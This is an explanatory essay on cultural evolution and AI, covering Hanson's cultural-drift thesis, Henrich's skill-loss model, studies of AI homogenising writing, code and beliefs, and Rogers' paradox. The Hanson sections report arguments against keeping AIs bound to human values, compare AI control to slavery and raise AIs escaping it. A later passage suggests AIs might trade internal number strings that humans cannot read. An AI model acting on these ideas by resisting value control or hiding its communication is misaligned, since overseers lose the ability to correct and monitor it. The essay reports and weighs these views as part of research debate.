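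In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson estimates that the progress still to come equals a little over half a century's worth at past rates. He then expects a long decline, after which insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, replace the present civilisation, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. He thinks the Amish could dominate in another couple of centuries. That seems early, because there are about 400,000 Amish now, and if their number keeps doubling every 20 years, there will be about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300.

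In his follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan accepts much of the diagnosis but considers the link between population and innovation its weakest part. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd, the pioneer of cultural evolution theory, thinks that schools and research institutions have made innovation depend less on population size than it did in villages. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

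Fertility is also only one trend. Contraception and city life reached many countries within a few generations, and they could have lowered birth rates everywhere even if cultures had stayed distinct. There is no second modern world with thousands of separate cultures to compare with this one. Hanson says low fertility is a symptom, and that culture would still go wrong in many other ways if someone cured it. He may be right, but those other failures would have to be measured before they could support his theory. Ivan's essay tentatively suggests mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness as examples.

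### How AI could inherit the fault

AI would remove the symptom, since people could make more machines whenever they wanted more workers, but Hanson doubts that it would remove the cause. He expects AI to be a "cultural intelligence" that, like people, gets its main norms and values from culture. He expects the same of brain emulations, or "ems", computer copies of individual human brains.

*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that selection in cultural evolution would probably be much stronger among digital minds. If people could copy these minds faster than the economy grew, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a mind, and minds with wasteful habits could not survive. Hanson compares this pressure to the poverty, disease and war that people faced centuries ago. When a commenter objected that a virtual world could easily prevent disease, Hanson pointed to computer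 viruses.

The other conditions look less promising. The digital economy might double every few months, so its cultures would have even less time to adapt. AIs that had learned from people to admire reformers would keep changing their norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Easy communication would reduce variety by pulling AIs toward a single culture, but different groups might handle the arrival of AI differently and so create new cultures.

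Hanson acknowledged to Ivan that strong selection would not be enough by itself. In the Price equation, a norm gains nothing from selection between groups if it is equally common in every group, however fast some groups multiply. A billion copies of one model could compete fiercely for work and still share a single culture.

Hanson disagrees most sharply with AI safety researchers about control. He argues that if people require AIs to keep human values, AI culture will follow human culture into decline. He considers this continued cultural drift a neglected drawback of AI safety. He also likens such control to slavery and expects people to fare worse if the AIs later escape it.

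This applies most clearly to a policy of keeping all of an AI's values the same as its makers'. Narrower controls would reduce variety much less. A rule that no AI may kill people would fix one norm, but AIs could still differ in how they cooperate, divide up work or treat risk. Hanson would need to show that the norms people most want to keep fixed are the ones that most need to evolve.

### Competition among AIs as a cure

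In a later post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is slightly more hopeful. Most people resist letting markets run more of human life, but they seem more willing to let them run the world of AIs. He thinks that if AI reaches roughly human level before civilisation declines, competition for profit could restore selection strong enough to end drift.

Hanson sees two ways for people to prevent this. They may love AIs too much and give them rights that shield them from markets, as people are shielded now, or fear AIs too much and pass laws that bind them to human culture. He would prefer people to see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". He returned to the theme in September 2026 in a post called *Don't Other AIs*. In an October post, *Directed Culture Trials*, he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and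 fragmentation.

Markets are an obvious candidate for a cure, because a company with a bad culture can go bankrupt without anyone dying. But this cure would work on norms and values only if AIs in different companies held different ones and those differences affected profits. Companies that all rented the same model from one supplier might compete hard without testing its values at all.

Competition among AIs would keep an economy growing and innovating while the human population fell, provided that digital minds could fully replace people, but it wouldn't make human norms more workable. Hanson expects human culture to become adaptive again eventually, but in a way few people would welcome. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that people used their new wealth to keep love, friendship, parenting and government free of the discipline that big companies imposed on work. He expects large capitalist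 organisations to end up constraining those parts of life too, perhaps sooner because of AI.

### Adaptive for whom, and for how long

A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* accused Hanson of using "adaptive" for several different things. A culture can be good at spreading itself or at helping its members have children. An AI can be good at earning money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. Success of one kind may reduce success of another. The commenter's example was capitalism, which makes companies and products multiply while people in capitalist countries have fewer children.

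Hanson would reply to the point about capitalism that births are controlled by norms rather than markets, and that these norms stop anyone from making a business of raising children. He told Ivan that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if the law let them sell the children at 18, though he recognises that most people hate the idea. A market could select for fertility in this way, but an AI economy would not need to, because it could grow without children.

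A reader of *AI is Acceleration* argued that if "adaptive" means good at lasting, the peasant cultures Hanson admires weren't adaptive, because modern culture replaced them. Hanson's theory allows for this, since a culture can outcompete its rivals for two centuries and collapse in the third. But that means a culture's success or failure today is weak evidence of which norms are adaptive in the long run.

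Anyone making this case also has to explain why losing a maladaptive culture would be bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* observes that if the Amish replaced everyone else, selection would have worked exactly as it should. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that such a replacement would destroy. He wrote that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop the Christians from replacing it.

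That is a good reason to care, but it comes from present values, not from evolution, and it makes Hanson's cure less attractive. He most wants to preserve open intellectual inquiry, but he admitted to Ivan that he isn't convinced capitalism strongly favours it, at least on abstract subjects. He is more confident that capitalism would make a culture adaptive, and he hopes people can attach what they love to something that survives. Competition among AIs could therefore produce a lasting civilisation without open inquiry.

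### Whether selection was ever strong

Hanson's account also depends on his claim that, before 1700, a peasant culture that adopted a harmful custom would die out or be absorbed by its neighbours. He gives no figures for how often this happened. Famine or a passing army could destroy a village whatever its marriage customs. Neighbouring villages also shared religions and copied each other, so hundreds of thousands of cultures may have contained much less variety than one would expect from so many.

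Weak selection could still have been enough if norms changed slowly. In the earlier example of two groups with shares of 20% and 80%, if each group loses 5 points a generation, the better group has to grow by 40% while the other stays the same size to keep the average steady. If each loses half a point, growth of about 3.4% is enough. Conservative peasants may therefore have needed very little selection to keep a useful norm. In that case, modernity did its damage mainly by speeding up change, and fierce competition among AIs would be an indirect remedy.

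Selection among groups also doesn't require any group to die. The villagers of Irakia copied their neighbours' pig-keeping, and whole nations have copied each other too. Ivan suggests in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that governments everywhere had learned to copy Britain by 1870, and that this is why people around the world wear suits and play football. Selection by copying is faster than any selection in Hanson's peasant world. But it also makes cultures more alike, and it responds to wealth and power that rivals can see at once, rather than to harmful norms whose effects take a century to appear. So Hanson's worry still stands, though modern selection looks stronger than he suggests.

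### A place for people

One commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Hanson agrees that people would lose their jobs. In *AI is Acceleration*, he predicts that wages will fall to what it costs to keep an AI running, which is well below what a person needs to live, and he advises people to insure themselves against this. He doesn't expect AIs to exterminate anyone, and has told worried readers that industry didn't exterminate traditional farmers and farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. One reader replied that foragers survived mainly where farmers couldn't reach the land or didn't want it.

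People could lose their place without violence. Suppose half of an AI economy consists of firms that give part of their income to people, and so grow by a factor of only 1.8 in the time the other firms take to double. After 20 doublings, the generous firms make up only 11% of the economy. If the other firms double every three months, this takes five years. A tax on all firms would remove the disadvantage, but people would have to remain powerful enough to collect it, and firms that found ways to avoid it would grow faster.

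Hanson's deeper answer is that no generation has controlled the next. He says descendants have always changed their values and eventually won most conflicts with their ancestors, who made great sacrifices for them anyway. He regards AIs as descendants too. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says people should let AIs change their values in roughly the same ways, and roughly as much, as humans would have changed theirs without AIs. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz says Hanson treats fears of AI doom as part of a broader fear of the future and of changing values.

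The comparison with children is limited because children who reject everything their parents believe still need food, sleep and company, which restricts how strange their culture can become. AIs learn about these needs from human writing but don't have them, and competition would preserve what they learned only where it helped them compete.

The comparison is harder still because, as Hanson accepts, AI culture would change much faster. If culture changed in step with the economy, and the economy doubled every three months instead of every 20 years, AIs would go through 800 years of cultural change in ten years. Earlier generations died before their descendants' values had moved that far, but people alive at the start of this change would have to live with the result.

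## The case that reliance on AI drains culture of variety

Hanson worries about losing the differences between whole cultures, but differences between individuals matter too. People often learn a skill by copying whoever does it best, so the skill can improve only if some learners do it differently from the person they copied. If AI helps everyone reach a decent result in much the same way, most people's work could get better while the best work stops improving.

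### How a skill improves or disappears

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models this process to explain why people in Tasmania lost so many tools. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people 200 km to the north used nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes. Earlier Tasmanians also made bone tools, but these became steadily rarer from about 8,000 years ago and then disappeared.

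In the model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, because it is hard to work out exactly what an expert is doing. But their results vary, and occasionally someone does better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies that person. On average, skill changes by this much in a generation:

change = −a + s × (0.577 + ln N)

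Here *a* is the typical copying error, measured from the expert's skill down to the learners' most common result, and *s* is the spread of the learners' results. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses to model those results. He states the equation for the group's average skill, but the best skill is expected to change at the same rate.

Average skill falls with copying error (*a*) and rises with variation among learners (*s*). Larger groups do better because they are more likely to include a learner who, by luck, does very well. If *a* is 5 and *s* is 1, a group of 100 gains about 0.18 points of skill a generation, while a group of 80 loses about 0.04. A group needs at least 84 learners to keep the skill, or 227 for a harder skill with *a* at 6.

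A group of 150 would therefore get better at the first skill while losing the second. Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly while skills that were harder to learn decayed. Archaeologists dispute whether population size explains the losses. The argument about AI depends only on the model's central claim that skills improve because learners' results differ.

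### AI as a complement and as a substitute

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add AI to Henrich's model and distinguish two ways of using it. Someone who uses AI as a complement might ask for suggestions about an essay and then write it themselves, while someone who uses it as a substitute asks for the whole essay and perhaps edits it.

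Zhong and colleagues assume that using AI as either a complement or a substitute helps people copy a skill more accurately but also makes their results more alike. In their main comparison, use as a complement lowers copying error by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while use as a substitute lowers both by 50%.

They simulated populations of 1,000 people, in which 10% started out using AI in one of these ways. In each generation, people copied the most skilled person they could find. They also compared themselves with someone chosen at random, and tended to adopt that person's way of using AI if that person was more skilled. Over 100 runs, the population with substitute users had the higher median skill at first, but the population with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

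The mechanism is easier to see with the skill from the earlier example. These numbers are illustrative and assume that all 100 people in a group use AI in the same way:

| | Copying error | Spread | Average learner compared with the expert | Change per generation | Change if the original error is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | −4.42 | +0.18 | −0.82 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.45 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
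| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.21 | +0.09 | −0.41 |

The average substitute user starts well ahead, only 2.2 points below the expert. But each substitute user's chance of beating the expert is about 0.7%, the same as without AI, and those who succeed do so by half the margin that people without AI do. Complement use roughly doubles the chance, to 1.5%. If the three groups start by copying the same expert, the average complement user overtakes the average substitute user in the third generation, and people without AI overtake the substitute users in the 26th.

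The last column shows that the result depends on the task. When the original error is 6, people without AI are losing the skill, and substitution halves the loss. Cutting error and spread by the same proportion always slows change by that proportion, whether the skill is improving or declining. At the same error, complement use turns the loss into a small gain. At an error of 8, though, substitution is slightly better than complement use, because accurate copying matters more than variety. Zhong and colleagues likewise find that complement use has less of an advantage in skills that are hard to copy, and give advanced mathematics as an example.

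A modest increase in the number of learners can also make up for the lost spread. In the example, 120 connected people who use AI as a substitute would improve as fast as 100 people without AI. Zhong and colleagues accept that AI could help people find better experts to copy, but doubt this would change how the two uses of AI compare.

In their main comparison, substitution slows progress considerably, while complement use hardly speeds it up. With the starting values in their supplement (an error of 1, a spread of 0.5 and 1,000 people), Henrich's equation gives a gain of 2.74 points a generation without AI, 2.76 with complement use and 1.37 with substitution.

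### Why people would choose substitution anyway

People compare themselves with others on today's results, which favour substitution. Zhong and colleagues found that in a single well-mixed population, both uses of AI displace working without it, and substitution then displaces using AI as a complement. This happened whatever values they chose for the learning process. Each person gains by switching, although everyone would eventually be better off if nobody did.

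Dividing people into groups can change which kind of AI use spreads. In another simulation, Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. When 85% of encounters happened within a person's own group, complement use took over all three. The group that began with complement users kept more variety, so its best performers eventually outperformed those in the other groups, and outsiders began to imitate its members. When anyone could meet anyone, substitute use took over instead.

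This result is less secure than the first. The run with 85% of encounters inside groups was a single simulation. When Zhong and colleagues varied that share over 100 runs, complement use won reliably only when the share was above about 90%. They also changed what complement use means, so that it lowers spread by 40% or 50% in the group simulations instead of 5%. With losses that large, Henrich's equation implies that any skill already improving without AI would improve more slowly under either use, even if complement use wins the contest between groups.

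Zhong and colleagues conclude that organisations should preserve boundaries between groups and that developers should train more varied AI models. They acknowledge that their own model lacks strong empirical support. It also leaves out some ways AI could help. People using AI might go through generations of learning faster, or consult several different systems. In the model, every improvement has to come from a person, but AlphaGo found strong Go moves that nobody had taught it.

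### Stories, essays and brainstorming

Zhong and colleagues assumed this loss of variety, but experiments suggest that it is real. Doshi and Hauser gave some writers AI-generated story ideas. Evaluators rated those writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes two similar results. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less varied when people wrote them with a model. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model felt more productive, but their ideas converged.

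These are controlled experiments, so they provide good evidence that AI caused the similarity in the finished work, but less evidence about what happens afterwards. A writer who accepts a suggested plot may later think of something quite different without AI, or may keep returning to the same sort of plot. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article that reviews research from several fields, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) say that studies following people over time are still lacking.

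The experiments also mostly study AI as a complement to people. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* observes that in most research on people working with AI, a person stays in charge of the task while AI supplies ideas or continuations. Studies of text that AI writes alone come closer to testing substitution. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each extra essay by a person added more new ideas to the collection than each extra essay by GPT-4. The researchers tried to make GPT-4's essays more varied by changing the prompts and settings, but the results still suggested that widespread use could reduce variety.

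One would expect this if substitution reduces variety more than complement use does. But the two kinds of study used different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether the true losses are anywhere near 5% and 50%. They also examined only one round of work, whereas the damage in the model builds up over many rounds of people copying one another.

### Polished writing and borrowed words

AI can make people's writing more alike without changing what they mean. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an earlier study of 880,000 texts, in which Sourati and colleagues found that AI kept the core content but made the texts simpler and more uniform.

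In their review, Sourati and colleagues report that after a model had polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, it was harder to predict an author's politics, personality, age or gender from the text. This can protect people's privacy, and a standard style may help writers who would otherwise face prejudice against their dialect. But polishing can also remove useful information. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to repeat themselves, misspell words or leave out small words such as "the", and a doctor or relative may miss these early signs if AI tidies up the writing.

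In the earlier example of the loop between people and models, the phrase kept becoming more common only if people copied what they read. Recordings of speech provide some evidence that they do. Hiromu Yakura, Levin Brinkmann and other researchers analysed 740,000 hours of recordings, including YouTube talks and podcasts, from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, people began using more of the words AI overuses, even on religious podcasts. The article lists "delve", "realm" and "meticulous" among the words that have become more common in writing and conversation. Brinkmann thinks people imitate such words unconsciously.

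Speech is a useful test because nobody can paste in a chatbot's reply while talking. Still, some speakers may have read from scripts that AI helped to write. Comparing recordings from before and after a date also can't rule out other causes, and the article doesn't give the size of the increase. A newly fashionable word adds to people's vocabulary at first, and reduces variety only if they stop using the alternatives.

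### Code that looks alike but works differently

Computer code makes it easier to separate style from ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors solve the same data problem. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026.

Programs on Kaggle have become much less varied in one small choice, the random seed. Programmers often set this number so that a program's random steps come out the same each time. Almost any number will do, but many choose 42 as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of Kaggle programs that set a seed used that number. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by an average of nearly 1.2 points a month afterwards.

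Burtch then compared whole programs using two measures. One was based on the literal code, such as names and commands. The other used a model designed to place programs close together if they have the same purpose or method. He tested both on invented programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming things, and each detected what it was supposed to.

The literal code became more alike. The average distance between programs in a contest was about 0.78 when ChatGPT came out, and then fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. Over three and a half years, that adds up to a drop of about 9%. Names and the code for loading and plotting data changed most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge. The literal code of people who had competed before ChatGPT came out also became more alike, so newcomers can't explain the whole change.

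Burtch found no clear trend towards similar approaches. He estimated that their variety fell by 0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so it could have fallen as much as the variety of literal code did. A second measure, of how many independent directions the approaches covered, did not fall.

He also used the style of comments in the code to estimate how much of it AI had written. In contests where the AI share was ten percentage points higher, the distance between programs was 0.017 lower in literal code and 0.009 lower in approach. Approaches may have converged a little where people used AI more, but the contests could also have differed in other ways.

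Burtch thinks the pattern reflects what people delegate. A competitor may tell AI which algorithm to use but say nothing about the seed. Choices that people make themselves stay varied, while those they leave to AI tend toward its defaults. This fits the distinction between using AI as a complement and using it as a substitute, but what people delegate can change. Someone who trusts AI to choose a better algorithm will delegate that choice too. Kaggle also rewards competitors for beating one another, which gives them a reason to look for unusual methods. Office workers or students may not have that incentive.

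### A false alarm on Reddit

Some studies of entire websites may have found convergence where there was none. Researchers often measure similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how closely the lists point in the same direction. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) show that some versions of this measure respond strongly to text length.

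Liu had previously studied 6.06 million comments on two political forums on Reddit. He found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. But the average length of conservatives' comments had also fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped falling. The measure gives shorter comments lower similarity scores, so conservatives' comments seemed to be growing more varied until 2022. When they stopped getting shorter, that apparent trend ended, and it looked as though something had begun to make them more alike.

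Liu and Shu tested this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any year. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. They also compared the first 10 words of 20,000 comments, then the first 150. Similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, an increase eight times the size of the original finding. Once they controlled for length, the difference between conservatives and liberals disappeared. The same kind of replacement also accounted for an apparent convergence in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

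AI may still have affected Reddit. With a corrected measure and a 2021–2022 baseline, all the groups' comments became more alike after 2022 than their earlier trends predicted. The monthly changes were similar among people in the same forum, whatever their politics, which suggests a cause within each forum.

The problem is most serious for studies that follow texts over time or compare texts of unequal length, and less serious for experiments that compare similar texts with an embedding designed for the purpose. Liu and Shu treat the effect that Doshi and Hauser found as real, and warn that a common correction can wrongly reverse it. As evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, the experiments are therefore stronger than the website studies, although they cover far fewer people and situations.

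### The lock-in hypothesis

Losing variety in beliefs could do more harm than losing variety in style. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that people and AI could teach each other the same mistake until neither can correct it. They call this lock-in, a state in which some ideas dominate and persist while the alternatives fade.

In the model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate a quantity, and each keeps making imperfect measurements of it. People tell the AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs with its own, and people then learn from its answer. But they treat the answer as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told the AI. They become more confident, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and the same evidence gets counted again.

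Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much the two sides trust each other. A trust level of 1 means treating the other side's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The group almost certainly never reaches the truth if:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in AI > 1

With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). Each trip round the loop then multiplies the confidence that comes from old exchanges by four, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors soon outweigh anything people observe later. If trust is only 0.05 in each direction, the product is 0.25, so the confidence from old exchanges fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer.

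Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, since 100 people and an AI need to trust each other only slightly more than 0.1 to meet it. But how easily it is met depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If the AI divides its trust so that each of 100 people gets a weight of 0.01, the product equals people's trust in the AI, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The authors accept that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people could pull beliefs back toward the truth.

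They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with different opinions. Another copy played an expert whose opinions, unknown to the others, came from them. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and one was whether population decline would be good for future generations. On all four, the group moved to one end of the range of opinion.

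The simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in when a language model plays every part. It is weak evidence about people, because copies of one model may agree far more readily than people with different lives and interests. The simulated people also had no new evidence, so they could not find out if they were wrong.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the ideas in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They treated a set of messages as more varied if two ideas chosen at random from it tended to be far apart on the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of ideas most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

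The variety of these ideas fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant, but because they ran in opposite directions, they provide no consistent evidence that using AI narrows what people talk about.

The better evidence for the hypothesis comes from model updates, when a new version replaced an old one. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that each version had learned from more recent human data, so a feedback loop should reduce variety faster after an update. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could examine. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the passage of time and other differences. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

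An update can change what people use a chatbot for, as well as what it has learned from them. If a new version is better at one kind of task, people may bring it more of those tasks and fewer of others. The authors say they aren't certain why the drops happened, and call the evidence preliminary. The data also record what people typed into a chatbot, not what they believe, so someone who stopped asking ChatGPT about religion may still hold the same religious beliefs. An experiment that randomly altered the answers people received could separate these explanations, and the authors suggest running one through a browser extension.

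Other experiments show more directly that AI can change opinions. Sourati and colleagues describe studies in which people wrote about social media with help from a model set up to favour or oppose it. The writers tended to adopt the model's position in their text, and a later survey showed that their own opinions had moved in the same direction.

Those models were slanted on purpose. An ordinary chatbot may have a less obvious influence, but it seems to offer a narrower range of views than people do. Sourati and colleagues report that when researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those of people in rich Western countries. If many people adopted its views, they would become more alike. There is separate evidence that models have a narrower range of opinions and that a slanted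 model can shift its users' opinions, but nobody has yet shown that everyday use has made a population's beliefs less varied.

### Was culture ever very original?

The statistician Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, thinks people should be less troubled that AI is formulaic. He argues that generative AI retrieves and combines existing material according to formulas, but much of human culture works the same way, and this is fine. Since the formulas are traditions, he sees AI as a machine for using tradition.

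Shalizi's sources include studies of how storytellers reuse the same kinds of characters and events in folktales, and how singers of long epics rely on stock phrases to compose as they perform. He also draws on the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores and passes on. The alphabet took intelligence to create, but people can now use it without reinventing it.

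This is a good reply to the complaint that AI merely recombines what people have already written. A culture can improve even when nearly everyone in it is unoriginal, as in Henrich's model, where all learners try to copy an expert and most produce something worse.

But variety among people doesn't require each of them to be original. A hundred villages might all have formulaic songs, but each with different formulas. Within a village, two singers who use the same stock phrases will perform an epic differently, and a pupil can copy the better performance. If both singers ask the same AI for the song, that difference may disappear, even if each AI song is as good and as original as the average song before it.

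AI could also give each singer access to far more traditions than any village had. Someone in Norway can ask for help with a Persian ghazal or a Japanese haiku without knowing anyone who writes them. This would increase variety across a population if different people asked for different things, but if most simply asked for a poem, they would tend to get the kind the model writes by default.

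## The case that AI could pass on culture better than people do

Variety helps a culture only if people keep the good ideas that arise, and they lose a lot of knowledge when they copy one another. In Henrich's model, most learners end up less skilled than the expert they imitate. If each generation learns 95% of what the last one knew and adds nothing, less than half is left after 14 generations. Brinkmann and colleagues note in *Machine culture* that people lose more when they only watch a skill than when someone explains it. Writing reduced these losses by giving knowledge a more permanent form.

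People are also slow to learn, and they copy useless habits. Rudolf Laine repeats a story about the mathematician Paul Erdős, who touched walls as he walked. Other mathematicians started doing the same, perhaps in case it was the secret of his success. In an essay on AI and wisdom, Laine argues that AIs might be much better than people at cultural evolution. A human skill can spread only after someone succeeds with it and others notice, and those others may then need months of practice to learn it. Once an AI has learned something, whoever runs it can copy the AI.

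AI could also recover knowledge that people have written down but never use. Nobody has time to read every paper on a subject, and readers can't ask a book questions. A language model can search a large literature and explain what it finds. People have also used language models to help revive dying languages. However, Brinkmann and colleagues warn that models handle languages badly when there is little text to learn from, so using AI to edit writing in a small language could damage that language.

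Preserving more of a culture doesn't always improve it. Astronomers who thought the planets circled the Earth kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to make their predictions fit their observations. Laine suggests that they might have kept the theory longer if AI had done the tedious arithmetic for them.

### Ways to copy what an AI has learned

The most complete way to pass on what a model has learned is to copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The copy keeps everything the model learned in training, including its mistakes. Laine points out that copies of the best AI at a task could almost immediately make up most of the AIs doing that task. But copying weights doesn't combine what different models have learned. If developers train one copy further in law and another in medicine, replacing the second with the first loses the medical training. Only those who have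 the weights can copy them, and many companies keep theirs secret.

Systems can also share written instructions, such as prompts or skill files, which are task notes that a system loads when needed. Models from different companies can read the same file, and people can check and correct it. The text can be copied exactly, but it contains only what someone managed to put into words. A file can include an instruction to run the tests before changing a program, but it can't include everything that makes someone a good programmer. Two models may also follow the same file differently.

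Lastly, developers can train one model on another's output. This can teach a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, even if their designs are quite different. The new model learns from examples, so it may do badly in rare situations that they leave out. It may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the examples. Laine notes that language models learn facts more readily from consistent sources. They could therefore learn more readily from a source that always makes the same mistake than from one that is usually right.

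Laine also suggests that AIs might stop using language among themselves and instead exchange the strings of numbers that represent concepts inside them. They might lose less information this way, but people would have to ask an AI to explain what it had passed on.

All these methods copy faster than people can. Laine thinks selection among the copies could eventually produce abilities no single AI could have devised, much as human culture produced the Fijian food taboos. He sees this as a reason to be careful about which AIs people copy, since people could also copy an AI because it is persuasive. Copying the best system everywhere also removes whatever the others did differently.

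### Rogers' paradox

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that easy copying doesn't necessarily make a population better informed, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Suppose that in one generation out of ten, at random, the world changes and all the old ways of behaving stop working. People who behave in the best way for the current world earn 1, and everyone else earns nothing. Those who learn for themselves always find the best behaviour, but the effort costs them 0.3, so they earn 0.7. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. They fail if that person was wrong or the world has changed since. In the long run, people earn these amounts on average:

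| Share of people who copy | Copiers earn | Those who learn for themselves earn | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When few people copy, copying earns more than learning alone, so more people take it up. But they then increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be generations out of date. When about 74% of people copy, copiers earn 0.7, the same as people who learn alone, and nobody gains by switching. The average is then the same as if copying were impossible. The average is higher when only half the population copies, but this doesn't last, because anyone still learning alone could earn more by copying.

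*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to this kind of model. The simulation ran 1,000 people for 200,000 steps, with a 1% chance at each step that the best behaviour would change. People could learn for themselves, copy someone else or copy the AI without penalty. After each step, the AI's knowledge became the average of everyone's. With or without the AI, about 58% of the population ended up with the right behaviour. This remained true when copying other people carried a higher penalty or was less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive.

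The paradox is less of a problem for Laine's argument than it first appears. It arises because people can use others' discoveries without doing the work themselves, so too few people make discoveries. A company that runs every copy of a model benefits from all of them. In the example above, it could incur the learning cost of 0.3 once to train one system and then make 1,000 copies, which works out to 0.0003 per copy. The problem returns if companies copy their rivals' models instead of doing their own research, or if people rely on an AI that knows only what people have told it.

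### Copying and then testing

People can also escape the paradox by copying first, checking whether the behaviour works, and learning for themselves if it doesn't. If everyone does this and the check is free and perfect, the copied behaviour works nine times out of ten and earns 1. The other time, the person learns alone and earns 0.7. The average is 0.97, so checking would still be better than only learning alone if it reduced the payoff by less than 0.27.

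A poor check is much less useful. If it catches only half the behaviours that don't work, the average falls to 0.88. If it catches a fifth of them, the average is 0.69, slightly worse than if nobody copied.

In Collins and colleagues' simulations, too, the population did better when people consulted the AI and then learned for themselves if its answer was wrong. The benefit was smaller when the world changed quickly. Deciding in advance whether to consult the AI didn't help in the same way. Making the AI unavailable whenever learning alone would have worked better led people to use it far less, but the population ended up no better informed.

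This strategy depends on AI giving answers that people can check, and on people remaining able to learn without AI. In another simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of success at learning alone by 10%, so ten uses left them with 35% of their original chance. The population then did worse than one in which people checked the AI's answers without losing their skills. When people could also learn from one another, which carried a larger penalty in the simulation, they gradually turned to each other and stayed well informed.

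An AI that investigates the world for itself can add to what people know as well as pass it on. In the simulations, the AI's investigations raised the population's knowledge considerably when they took few resources and usually succeeded. When they took few resources but were often wrong, people became worse informed unless they checked the AI's answers.

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends the simulation to several AI systems and finds that directing each learner to a suitable source also resolves the paradox. But whoever directs the learners has to know which source is reliable, so someone still has to test the sources.

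### What Go and chess players learned

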